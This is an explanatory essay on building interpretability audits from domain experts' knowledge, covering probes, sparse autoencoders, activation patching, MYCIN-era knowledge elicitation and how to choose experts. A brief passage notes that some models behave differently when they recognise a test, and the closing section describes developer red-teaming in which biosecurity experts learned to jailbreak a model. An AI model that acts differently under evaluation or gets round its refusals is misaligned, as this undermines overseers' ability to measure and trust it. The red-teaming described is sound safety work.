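# Eliciting domain expert knowledge to build interpretability audits in specialized fields

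## What an expert-built interpretability audit is

An interpretability audit is a planned check of whether a language model's internal activity, as well as its output, matches a stated claim about how the model reasons. In an expert-built audit, the claim comes from people who work in the field, such as doctors, lawyers, biologists or programmers. They decide which facts should change an answer. Interpretability researchers then examine the model's internal activity to test whether those facts affect its answer as the experts say they should.

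Such a check is needed when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital's model advises against an operation for a 72-year-old woman with severe heart disease, and the surgeon agrees because of the heart disease. The model may have based its advice on the disease too, or it may follow a crude rule that old people should not have surgery. Both lead to the same advice for this patient, and for most patients in an ordinary test set, because older patients tend to be sicker. They lead to different advice only for patients such as a fit 80-year-old or a very ill 30-year-old. A shortcut is a pattern like the age rule, which gives right answers on ordinary cases without the reasoning the field requires.

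Testing outputs alone can miss the age rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, points out that two models with identical behaviour may run very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. Test scores are also less reliable, according to the survey, because test questions leak into training data and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Output tests can still expose the age rule, with far less work than examining the model's internals, but only if a tester thinks of the fit 80-year-old.

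Much of what experts could contribute is tacit knowledge, which they use in practice but do not, or cannot readily, put into words. For example, a family doctor uses tacit knowledge when she hears a patient's breathing over the telephone and sends an ambulance before she could list her reasons.

### The internal methods

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines medical triage in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model has 28 layers, each of which computes 3,584 numbers for every word or piece of a word.

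A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from those numbers. Given the activations from a few hundred patient notes, it might learn to tell notes about people over 70 from the rest. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 would score a random note about someone over 70 higher than a random note about someone younger nine times in ten. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

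A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many learned directions, called SAE features, most of which are meant to be inactive on any given input. If a feature responds to "elderly", "aged 81" and "nursing home", a researcher may label it "old age". The label is a guess, since the feature might instead respond to frailty.

Probes and features describe what a model represents internally, but to learn what its output depends on, researchers must change those internals. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. For example, researchers could run the note about the 72-year-old, replace some activations with those from the same note with the age changed to 32, and check whether the advice switches to surgery. Ablation removes or zeroes an internal component to see what depends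 on it. If the advice against surgery disappears when the "old age" feature is set to zero, the advice depended on that feature.

### From a judgement to a verdict

An audit starts with an expert's judgement, which is turned into a scenario (a short case with the expert's answer and reason on record), followed by a predicted difference inside the model, a test and a verdict. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a University of Oxford research agenda by the researcher who also led the survey, contains a good example of the middle steps. A component inside a medical model activates on "patient age 72" and might detect either age or risk. The agenda proposes two kinds of patient to tell these possibilities apart, a young one with many risk factors and an elderly one with few.

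That test becomes a small audit when a surgeon supplies the judgement to be checked. She judges that the advice should depend on a patient's risk and not on age alone. The two patients are the scenarios. The prediction, written down before anyone looks inside the model, is that the component behind the advice will be strongly active for the sick young patient and weakly active for the fit old one. Researchers measure the component's activity, then ablate the component and check whether the advice changes. They may conclude that the model follows the surgeon's distinction, that it does not, or that the test was inconclusive.

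No established procedure joins all these steps yet. Basu and colleagues come close in medicine. A physician wrote 200 cases, the team added 200 real patient messages, and three physicians labelled them before the researchers examined the model's internals. The labels covered whether a hazard was present, how severe it was and what to do about it. These labels record conclusions, but an audit of reasoning also needs the decisive fact, which is the one experts say should change the judgement.

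### The Oxford agenda

Barez's agenda, dated 8 January 2026, starts with a general practitioner who uses an AI system for diagnosis. She enters the symptoms and the system suggests a condition, but after years of training she senses that something is wrong, so she asks the system why it chose that condition. Barez argues that current systems may answer with a justification made up after the fact, a generic confidence score, or the same conclusion reworded. The doctor needs a faithful account of what happened inside the model, in terms she can reason about.

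Barez's agenda criticizes interpretability for being "by ML researchers, for ML researchers". The field leaves out the doctors, lawyers and engineers who use AI systems and know when they fail, and it describes its findings in terms of attention heads and feature activations, which don't help a doctor weighing a diagnosis. Eric Wong made a similar complaint in the workshop talk *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, asking why domain experts have "largely stayed away" after years of research and blaming explanations that do not fit how an expert thinks. The complaint probably holds better for research on model internals than for industry. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, where making sense of a model often meant cooperation between people in different roles. Even so,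 17 of the 22 described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers.

Barez proposes a system in which the expert uses a target model. A second model, the investigator, is trained to read the target's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. An agent turns the expert's requests into technical operations. The expert could also ask for a correction, which the system would write permanently into the target model.

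The most useful part of the agenda for audits is its measure of explanations. Barez would judge an explanation by its error detection rate. Experts review a set of model predictions that includes known errors, and the test is how many they catch with the explanation, compared with no explanation or with the model's own account of its reasoning. The agenda pairs this with a false-alarm rate, and both are needed. Suppose 20 of 100 predictions are wrong. Without help, doctors catch 10 of the errors and wrongly flag 4 of the 80 correct predictions. With an explanation, they catch 15 errors but wrongly flag 24 correct predictions. Detection has risen from 50% to 75%, but false alarms have risen from 5% to 30%, so the explanation may have done little more than make the doctors suspicious.

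The measure can also mislead because an explanation could prompt a useful second look while describing the model's computation wrongly. The agenda therefore includes a separate test of faithfulness, which involves changing whatever the explanation identifies as important and checking that the output changes as predicted.

Barez calls all of this "a proposed research agenda, not a finished system", and the Foresight Institute's 2026 project page, *Fazl Barez*, describes it in the future tense ("We will build"). The agenda reports no trial in which doctors caught more errors.

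### The patient who had just flown

One of the agenda's examples shows why experts have to be involved early. A patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection and antibiotics. The imagined system reports that features for lung infection were strongly active while those for air travel and jet lag were inactive. The agenda concludes that the model chose a "worst-case diagnosis" over jet lag, which it considers more probable.

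Jet lag does not fit these symptoms. The NHS's *Jet lag* page lists poor sleep, tiredness, trouble concentrating, upset digestion and mild anxiety, but not cough or breathlessness. A long flight matters to a doctor because hours of sitting still slow the blood in the legs, where a clot can form, break off and lodge in the lungs. This is called a pulmonary embolism, and it can be fatal. *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Pulmonary Embolism*, Reyes and Abe's chapter in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2026 travel handbook, lists unexplained shortness of breath and cough among the most common signs. It also reports that long flights may raise the risk of clots two- to fourfold, though the data are inconsistent. The NHS's *Pulmonary embolism* page tells people with sudden difficulty breathing to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department.

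So a clinician would probably weigh infection against a clot. This reverses the example, because the neglected fact now points to something more dangerous than the model's answer, and infection is no longer the worst case.

The model's answer may still be the most likely one. Reyes and Abe cite estimates of one clot per 4,656 or per 6,000 passenger journeys on flights of over four hours, and TravelHealthPro's *Venous thromboembolism*, British guidance for travellers, gives a rate of about five clots reaching the lungs per million flights of over twelve hours. Cough is also weak evidence for a clot. Among 360 patients with pulmonary embolism described in *Clinical Presentation of Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, 78% had sudden breathlessness and only 4% had a cough, which fits poorly with the handbook's list. But a cough can also mislead doctors. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic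 delay in pulmonary embolism*, van Maanen, Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues (2022) found a mean delay of 6.3 days before diagnosis, and all three studies that looked at coughing linked it to longer delay. The case report *Pulmonary thromboembolism* describes a 63-year-old woman whose chest pain and bloody cough began on a long train journey. She had a clot, but doctors diagnosed pneumonia and gave her antibiotics.

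An auditor could have looked up only part of this. *Venous thromboembolic diseases* (2020), a guideline from NICE, England's clinical standards body, has doctors estimate the probability of a lung clot with a points system called the Wells score. A flight earns no points, because the item for immobility requires more than three days of it. A total above 4 makes a clot "likely", and one of the two heaviest items adds 3 points if any alternative diagnosis is less likely than a clot. The guideline leaves that comparison to the doctor's judgement. Van Maanen and colleagues note that the score helps only a doctor who already suspects a clot. The flight has its effect earlier, by raising that suspicion, which is a step the points table doesn't include.

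The slip doesn't affect the agenda's argument, since Barez uses medicine as an accessible illustration. But researchers who built an audit from the contrast as written would search the model for a jet lag feature and penalize the model for rightly ignoring jet lag. They would have no reason to look for any internal trace of a clot. A clinician could correct the error in minutes, and could also suggest which details to vary, such as how suddenly the breathlessness began, to turn one case into a set.

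### Holding a distinction and using it

Even if the contrast is right, it is easy to confuse whether the model represents the expert's distinction with whether it uses that distinction. A probe helps answer the first question. If it can separate patients for whom a clot is a realistic possibility from the others, the information is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues stress in their survey that this shows only what a classifier can decode, so the model's answer may depend on something else.

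Basu and colleagues tested Qwen on 400 cases, of which 144 were hazards, meaning the patient needed urgent attention, and 256 were benign. Qwen's written answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%, while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers then tried to make the model use the information the probe had detected. Raising the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards, out of 3,695 candidates, changed no answers. Shifting activations towards those of the hazards the model had flagged, a variant of patching, corrected 6 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 6 of the 65 hazards it had previously flagged. A strong push along a similar direction worked best, correcting 19 misses and introducing 4 new ones.

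The gap between the knowledge the model holds and the knowledge it uses is probably real, but smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues put it at 53 percentage points, a figure they got by subtracting a detection rate from an AUC, which are different quantities. The cases also came from two sources, which made the probe's task easier. The physician who wrote cases for the study supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only a text's source would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The repairs may also have failed because the SAE, which was small and trained only on these 400 cases, was too poor a tool for steering.

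This matters for the agenda, which treats a successful correction as proof that researchers have found the right component. Success is good evidence that they have, but failure is much weaker evidence that they haven't, because identifying a mechanism correctly does not guarantee control over the behaviour, as the survey by Barez and colleagues notes.

In the flight case, an auditor would run the model on the breathless patient twice, once with the flight mentioned and once without, and copy activations from the run without the flight into the run with it. If the model had advised a test for a clot and no longer does, the copied activations carried something that the answer depended on. If the advice stays the same, the model may represent the flight but not use it. The auditor may also have patched the wrong layer, or another part of the network may carry the same information.

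## What expert systems taught about getting knowledge out of experts

In the flight case, the audit depends on a clinician mentioning the clot. Computer scientists faced the problem of getting such knowledge out of specialists after they began building expert systems in the second half of the 1960s. These programs did specialist work using knowledge that human experts had helped to supply, often written as rules. A Stanford University team built MYCIN, an influential early expert system, in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book on MYCIN, gives its size as 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables.

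### From interview to rule

*Knowledge Engineering*, an earlier chapter of the same book, describes how a knowledge engineer mediated between the expert and the program. The two first talked at length so that the engineer could learn the field's vocabulary and how the expert divided up a problem. The expert then told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases, and they discussed anything that had gone wrong. The expert then tried new cases until a fault appeared, and they returned to changing the rules.

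The chapter reproduces a 1974 exchange in which a user added one rule to the program. The user typed four conditions in ordinary English: the organism is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that does not hold a standard laboratory stain), is anaerobic (grows without oxygen), came from the blood, and probably entered the body through the gut. The conclusion was "it is probably a bacteroides", a type of bacterium. The program asked for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. The program then printed its version of the rule, which split "gram negative rod" into a stain and a shape, making five conditions, and replaced "probably" with 0.9. The user typed YES, and the program added the rule as Rule 200.

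MYCIN worked backwards. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify it and checked their conditions, printing a question for the doctor whenever it lacked a fact. A doctor who typed WHY saw the rule that had prompted the question, but not why the rule was true. For example, Rule 200 leaves out the reason the point of entry matters, which is that bacteroides normally live in the gut. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) quotes a similar rule without the conditions about blood and gut, and that rule's certainty is only 0.6.

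### The bottleneck

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the main technical problems in building expert systems. He also held that a system's performance depends critically on how much knowledge it contains. Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, trace the "bottleneck" metaphor to that principle. If performance depends on knowledge, the slow step is acquiring it. The claim became common, and Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, found that most authors on the subject quoted either Feigenbaum or a 1983 textbook for it.

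The Stanford group had run into the difficulty by 1970 with DENDRAL, a chemistry program in which even the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code. MYCIN kept its knowledge in separate rules, which made it easier to extend, though less than the team had hoped. Part of the problem was that the engineer didn't know the field. Shaw and Gaines (1996), in *Requirements Acquisition*, quote the 1983 textbook's warning that the words an expert uses with a novice are often inadequate for solving the problem.

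*Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, calls the bottleneck the main reason such systems never became widespread. MYCIN's builders also faced practical obstacles. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the computers that could run the program were too expensive for a hospital ward.

### Good advice in a blind test

MYCIN's advice was good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who did not know how the program worked. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written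 them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. MYCIN's treatment covered the organism responsible in every case where a treatment existed, while the student's failed in three. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, only two more than the best faculty member, but it clearly performed at about the level of the specialists.

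The raters saw only prescriptions, so the result doesn't show how MYCIN arrived at them. Two of the explanations Yu and colleagues offer for its success have little to do with reasoning like a doctor: the program never left a rare disease out of consideration, and the team kept it up to date.

### Rules without reasons

Clancey, who had worked on the evaluation, discovered how much the rules left out when he used them in GUIDON, his tutoring program for medical students. GUIDON could show a student a rule but could not explain why the rule was true, or why a doctor would ask one question before another, because nobody had recorded those reasons.

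The rule for alcoholic patients has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, the rule gives some support to two particular bacteria, with certainties of 0.3 and 0.2. Only the fifth condition is the medical evidence the rule is about. The first three set the context and make the program settle broad questions before narrow ones, and the fourth stops it from asking whether a child drinks. The rule leaves out the causal explanation, which is that alcoholics are more likely to inhale bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have weaker defences against infection.

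Clancey and his colleagues needed many hours with the original authors to untangle the rules for a successor, NEOMYCIN. A researcher who read the alcoholic rule literally would write audit scenarios that varied all five conditions. She would expect a sound model to treat a patient of 16 differently from one of 18, and would count it as a fault if the model's activations for the two did not differ.

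### Tidied accounts

Asking experts for the missing reasons does not always produce them. Clancey reports that physicians very often could not explain rules they believed and followed, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they consciously took. In *Problem Solving is What You Do When You Don't Know What to*, Kochevar and Johnson observe more generally that people typically lose the ability to say what they do as they become skilled at it.

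An explanation that experts give readily can also be wrong. For a long time, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. According to Clancey, research has discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful sign.

Experts may also describe the method they think they ought to use instead of the one they actually use. Alex d'Agapeyeff's company, Expertech, sold tools for building business expert systems. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, he observes that family doctors with a full waiting room seem to jump to a diagnosis from a few facts and then check whether it fits the symptoms. This isn't the approved method, and he suspects that most experts work the same way but are reluctant to admit it at first. He calls the convention of writing up decisions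 as a series of logical steps "a courtesy unconnected with reality". These are his impressions, not measurements, but they agree with what Clancey heard from physicians.

Shaw and Gaines go further and argue that much of what experts report did not exist before the interview, because the expert and engineer construct it together. Researchers later developed interview methods to get closer to what experts actually do. An auditor who doesn't use these methods may record the textbook order, from symptoms to diagnosis, and look for that order in the model's layers. She could then fail a model for forming an early guess and checking it, as a good family doctor does.

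### A format that changes the knowledge

Even an accurate account had to be written as a rule with conditions, a conclusion and a single number for certainty. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that this number mixed the strength of the evidence for an organism with the danger of leaving it untreated. Separating the two would have required more precision than the experts were willing or able to give. Doyle's *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* likewise argues that experts struggle to attach reliable numbers to rules.

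The software also affected the numbers. To keep consultations short, MYCIN pursued only possibilities with a certainty above 0.2. Two pieces of evidence worth 0.1 each combined to 0.19, because the second added only a tenth of the remaining 0.9. Two such rules for streptococcus would therefore not be enough for MYCIN to consider it, and rule writers sometimes chose their numbers with the cut-off in mind. This probably did little harm to the advice, since the team found that it hardly mattered whether a rule carried 0.7 or 0.8, but it does make the numbers a poor record of what the experts believed.

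The format could also obscure a simple idea. MYCIN's rule for protein in the spinal fluid has five ranges and 18 certainty values. When Clancey graphed it, he found a relation that an expert could state in one sentence: a protein level below 40 suggests a virus, and one above 100 suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. Nwana and colleagues describe research that attributes such problems to putting knowledge into a system's format before analysing it. Other formats were possible. For example, the legal systems HYPO and CATO compared cases by the facts that favoured each side.

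Auditors will repeat the error if they ask experts for whatever is easiest to train a probe on. A clinician asked to score the breathless traveller from 0 to 1 for a lung clot might write 0.6 because she thinks a clot is likely, or because a missed clot can kill. Her scores might then make a model look wrong when it correctly represents likelihood and danger separately.

### One expert's word

Several experts contributed to MYCIN, but the team had no tools for reaching a consensus when those experts thought in different concepts. Its best solution was to appoint a "czar" who kept the rules consistent. This made the system coherent but risked hiding disagreements, which the blind evaluation showed could be serious. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin. Four of the eight outside specialists prescribed the same, while the other four added a second drug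 and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A rule based on any one specialist's judgment would not have shown that the others were divided.

Managers may also choose the wrong expert. D'Agapeyeff warns that they tend to nominate somebody from head office or the research department, who may not know the tricks of people doing the job. He takes an example from Richard Perkin of Britain's National Coal Board. When a machine breaks down underground, experienced people go to extreme lengths to keep dirt out of its control units, because opening one may mean taking the whole machine out of the mine for cleaning. Head office may not appreciate this, so an audit based on its scenarios could penalize a model for advising a miner to try everything else before opening the control unit.

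### Unusual cases and old rules

Rules that work on ordinary cases can fail when circumstances change. Clancey describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a form of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the organism to the coast, so patients caught it without travelling. Human experts could explain these cases because they knew that travel mattered only as a way of being exposed to the organism. MYCIN lacked that knowledge. It could even accept impossible information, as when the computer scientist John McCarthy entered a male patient's sample as amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb.

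Failures on unusual cases matter because doctors seek help with those cases. *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* criticizes most diagnostic programs for requiring the physician to know the right set of candidate diseases in advance, because in a real quandary the physician doesn't know that set.

Rules also go out of date. In one of the ten evaluation cases, MYCIN had an advantage because its rules included a drug combination described only in recent specialist journals. Its medical collaborators were leaving the project by 1977, and the team retired the rules in 1978. If doctors had kept using them, the drug knowledge that gave MYCIN this advantage would eventually have become outdated and made its advice worse.

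This predicts two mistakes in audits. If the scenarios come only from routine cases, the audit cannot distinguish a model that has learned the rule "ask about travel" from one that has learned why travel matters. If a scenario is based on an old guideline, the audit will mark a correct newer answer as wrong.

### The practitioners' reply

Much of this evidence comes from one academic project, and people who built business systems reported an easier time. *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, the journal editorial introducing d'Agapeyeff's article, describes a gulf between researchers and industry large enough to be "a serious concern". D'Agapeyeff drew on about 2,000 sets of rules that his company and its customers had built. He writes that early developers at Unilever and the chemical company ICI found elicitation was not a major problem when the expert liked the software and believed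 in the project, and that his own company had a similar experience. In his view, a willing expert "will exhaust any knowledge engineer", and he could not understand where researchers had got the idea that experts were inarticulate and easily bored.

In an early experiment, Expertech persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but nontrivial conditions. By the end, the doctors concluded that they could agree on draft rules once they focused on writing them out explicitly, but the drafts were far from complete.

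D'Agapeyeff had a low opinion of interviews without feedback. In his method, the engineer drafted some rules, the expert corrected them, and the program ran on new data until it made a mistake. The mistake often prompted the expert to mention a factor the engineer had never heard of. One system for teachers treated a child's implausible account of repeated bruising as a reason to alert social services. The expert knew that an abused child may lie to protect a parent, whereas a layperson might expect the child to report the abuse.

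D'Agapeyeff had a product to sell, and he admits that his evidence is mainly anecdotal. His experts were also willing volunteers, and he thought a project that conscripted its expert would probably fail. But a British survey that Nwana and colleagues cite supports him in part. Developers in the survey said the difficulty lay in making sense of the knowledge and organising it, not in getting it from the expert. The reply answers the charge that experts cannot or will not talk well, but it does less to show that the resulting rules describe how they think, because 18 doctors can agree on a rule that none of them uses.

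The two sides differ most over what experts do when no rule fits. Clancey thinks they reason from causes, as in the Bay Area outbreak, while D'Agapeyeff thinks they look for relationships that have worked before, without any deeper model. The two are much closer on ordinary cases, since Clancey also believes doctors go almost directly from findings to conclusions and use causes mainly to check the result or explain something odd. An auditor should therefore not expect to find a full causal chain inside a model handling a routine case.

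Both sides also found that experts are better at correcting a rule when given a particular case than at stating a rule in the abstract. This suits audits, which are built from cases.

### How much knowledge an audit needs

An expert system needs enough knowledge to do the job. MYCIN had to choose among 120 organisms and calculate doses for newborns as well as adults. Vlaanderen describes a "completeness mismatch" between a program that needs all the relevant knowledge and an expert who is not aware of everything he knows. This is less of a problem for an audit, because it needs only enough knowledge to tell good reasoning from bad.

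MYCIN's rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight illustrates the difference. The drug can permanently blacken their teeth, but Clancey points out that a doctor may have to prescribe it anyway if the infection could kill the child. An auditor could test whether a model accounts for this with two scenarios, a six-year-old with a minor infection and a six-year-old who may die without the drug. A model that follows the bare rule will advise against tetracycline in both cases, whereas one that weighs the damage to teeth against the risk of death will advise against it only for the first child. To design this test, the auditor needs to know the reason for the rule, which MYCIN didn't need in order to apply it. She doesn't need to know the right dose or how to identify the organism.

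## Choosing the question and the experts, and what red teams do

A usable audit question includes a distinction that competent practitioners draw, a plausible shortcut that would usually give the same answer, and a consequence if the model takes the shortcut. The tetracycline test has all three. The shortcut is applying the age rule alone, and a child may die if the model takes it.

### Questions worth auditing

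An employment lawyer might ask whether a model classifies a worker by how she works or by the label in her contract. Courts in Britain and the United States look at facts such as who sets the hours, so a company can't turn an employee into an independent contractor just by labeling her one. Most contracts carry the right label, so a model that only read the label would usually be right. But it would misclassify a worker whose label was wrong, and she might never claim the minimum wage she was due.

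The question of what a model can and cannot do in legal work is too broad for an audit. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists roughly that question as a starting point for testers with legal knowledge. The question suits a first exploration, when nobody knows what will go wrong, but it doesn't specify a distinction to test, so an auditor wouldn't know which facts to vary.

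Suppose a model reads about a biology experiment in which cells died after researchers added a drug. A biologist would check whether cells given only the solvent, the liquid that carries the drug, also died, because some solvents kill cells. An auditor could ask whether the model's conclusion depends on that comparison. The model might instead use a shortcut and blame the drug whenever treated cells die. This is usually right because researchers normally use a harmless amount of solvent, but it could lead a laboratory to pursue a drug that does nothing. Asking which base pairs with adenine in DNA would make a poor audit because biologists remember that it is thymine, so there is no reasoning for a shortcut to replace.

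A security reviewer might worry about a web form that passes text to a database, since attackers can type commands into the form. Programmers often guard against this with a function that cleans the text. The reviewer could ask whether a model that calls the program safe is relying on what the function does or on its name. A function called "sanitize" usually does clean the text, but one that returned it unchanged could let an attacker read the whole database. A model's preference for tabs or spaces isn't worth auditing, because good programmers disagree about it and neither choice breaks anything.

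Experts should help choose the question, as the jet lag example showed, but machine-learning researchers seldom ask them to. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers that involved experts or non-experts in machine-learning systems. They counted 84 instances of these people supplying data or explaining facts, and only 4 of experts helping decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's internal teams usually set the first priorities because they know the model, and outside experts then narrow or broaden them. The same division would suit an audit, since researchers know what they can measure but need practitioners to tell them which mistakes matter.

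### Who counts as an expert

In 51 of the 112 papers, Díaz and Smith found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert or non-expert, and for 29 papers they could not infer any. One paper described its system's evaluators as "experts in biology", but they were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The review covered only papers with a term such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in the title. Researchers who put such a term in a title probably use it more carefully than most, so criteria may be missing even more often in the wider literature.

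Where the basis for choosing experts was clear, it was most often a job, a degree or a certificate. These criteria can miss the right people. In one study the review describes, social work students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed despite their training.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005), a handbook of methods for studying skilled work, uses a scale of proficiency borrowed from the craft guilds. A journeyman works competently without supervision. An expert is also unusually accurate, can handle rare and tough cases, and has the respect of other practitioners. Audits depend on unusual cases, so they need people from the upper end of this scale. Hoffman recommends using more than one kind of evidence to identify these people.

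Years of practice are the easiest evidence of expertise to collect. One rule of thumb requires ten years of full-time work, which Hoffman converts to 16,000 hours, and another, from research on chess, requires 10,000 hours. He also suggests halving reported hours, because early time-and-motion studies found that workers spent only about half their time on the work itself. That reduces the ten years to 8,000 hours, below the chess figure, so neither threshold is very reliable. The senior weather forecasters in one of his projects had logged 40,000 to 50,000 hours. Breadth of experience also matters, since a lawyer who has handled property sales for twenty years may never have argued about a worker's status.

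Experts with recent casework are less likely to give outdated rules or to be the kind of head-office nominee d'Agapeyeff warned about. Hoffman advises including at least some people who do the job every day, because they know things no manual contains. One forecaster predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of a building. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, she expected pilots to stay on the ground until after lunch.

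Colleagues may know who is good at the job, and Hoffman's version of a sociogram, a survey of relations within a group, collects their opinions. Practitioners rate one another's knowledge, accuracy and speed in sizing up a situation, ideally without the interviewer learning whom they are rating. They also rate each colleague on a scale from following checklists to understanding causes. This last rating is especially useful to an auditor, who needs experts' reasons as well as their answers.

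### How well these signs predict accuracy

None of this evidence is strong. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) studied 123 participants from medicine, ecology and related fields in six workshops. The participants rated one another, sometimes after introductions of only about a minute, and then estimated quantities whose true values the researchers could check. The ratings closely matched people's opinions of themselves and tended to rise with years of experience, but they were a poor guide to accuracy. On the first attempt, the correlation between people's ratings and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across workshops, where a negative figure means better-regarded people were closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but four of the six were negative and each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so the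 study could have missed a modest advantage for the better regarded.

Results for credentials are mixed. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a relevant formal qualification judged wounds with 85% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for people with little work experience. Qualifications and confidence had a significant effect, but work experience did not. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 participants in natural resource management, found no clear differences by title, age or employer. Participants who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

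*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* asked participants which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Education, publications and experience did not predict accuracy, but the more accurate participants were more likely to say that a claim was outside their field. That analysis was exploratory, but an auditor should probably count it in a candidate's favor when they decline a question as outside their field.

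These studies scored estimates, diagnoses and predictions. In an audit, experts have to say which fact should change a judgement and why, and people who are good at the first kind of task may not be good at the second. It therefore makes sense to draw up a shortlist based on credentials, practice and reputation, then give each candidate a few cases with settled outcomes and ask for their reasoning as well as their answers.

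### How many experts

One expert is easier to work with than several, but *Playing a Strategy Game with Knowledge-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that some problems need a team in which each member knows only part of the field. Several experts may also supply conflicting rules. Builders of expert systems treated such conflicts as mistakes because their programs needed unambiguous knowledge. An auditor can use them to identify cases that are poor ones for marking a model right or wrong, such as the one where eight specialists split evenly over MYCIN's treatment of a patient.

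Published advice on how many experts to consult varies widely. According to *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how clinical trials use expert opinion, the common protocols recommend 4 to 10 experts because larger groups are hard to manage. The review cites one study that found diminishing benefits beyond 12, and notes that few publications explain their choice. *Causal knowledge engineering* (2024) recommends workshops of 3 to 8 experts lasting two to four hours, with one-to-one sessions for exploring a single person's view in depth. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for interviews with more than 15 experts, although researchers can base the number on when interviews stop producing anything new. It allows three to six months for the work.

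The numbers differ partly because the tasks differ. When experts estimate a quantity, averaging cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. For example, if any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging four experts reduces the typical error by 31%, eight by 38% and sixteen by only 41%. Averaging is still worthwhile, because in most of the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its best-regarded member's estimate, or more accurate.

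Collecting relevant facts is different, because only one clinician has to mention the clot. If one clinician in five would mention it, the chance that at least one of *n* clinicians does is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 59% for four clinicians, 89% for ten and 96% for fifteen. These figures assume the clinicians think independently. People who trained together may overlook the same things, so an auditor should look for experts from different schools and workplaces.

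An audit involves both collecting distinctions from experts and having experts judge the finished scenarios. A reasonable but untested plan is to interview ten to fifteen people separately, then have three to five of them judge each scenario.

### How developers work with experts

AI developers already hire specialists for red-teaming, which means probing an AI system for failures or dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early exercise in biology. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, testing whether its model could produce harmful biological information. The company and the experts first defined what kind of information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be.

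Anthropic paired specialists with people who knew language models, because a biologist may not know how to get the most out of one. The experts also learned to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its refusals. They worked through a secure interface without the monitoring used on the public version. The company kept the detailed findings private, but it developed quantitative tests from the project and aimed to automate them for use on later models.

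OpenAI chooses its testers to fit the open questions about a system. Ahmad and colleagues report that the company focused on areas such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, but on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The testers' instructions may cover the model's known limits, its safeguards, what to test and how to record results. Testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions, while those in a more structured exercise may get a threat specified in advance.

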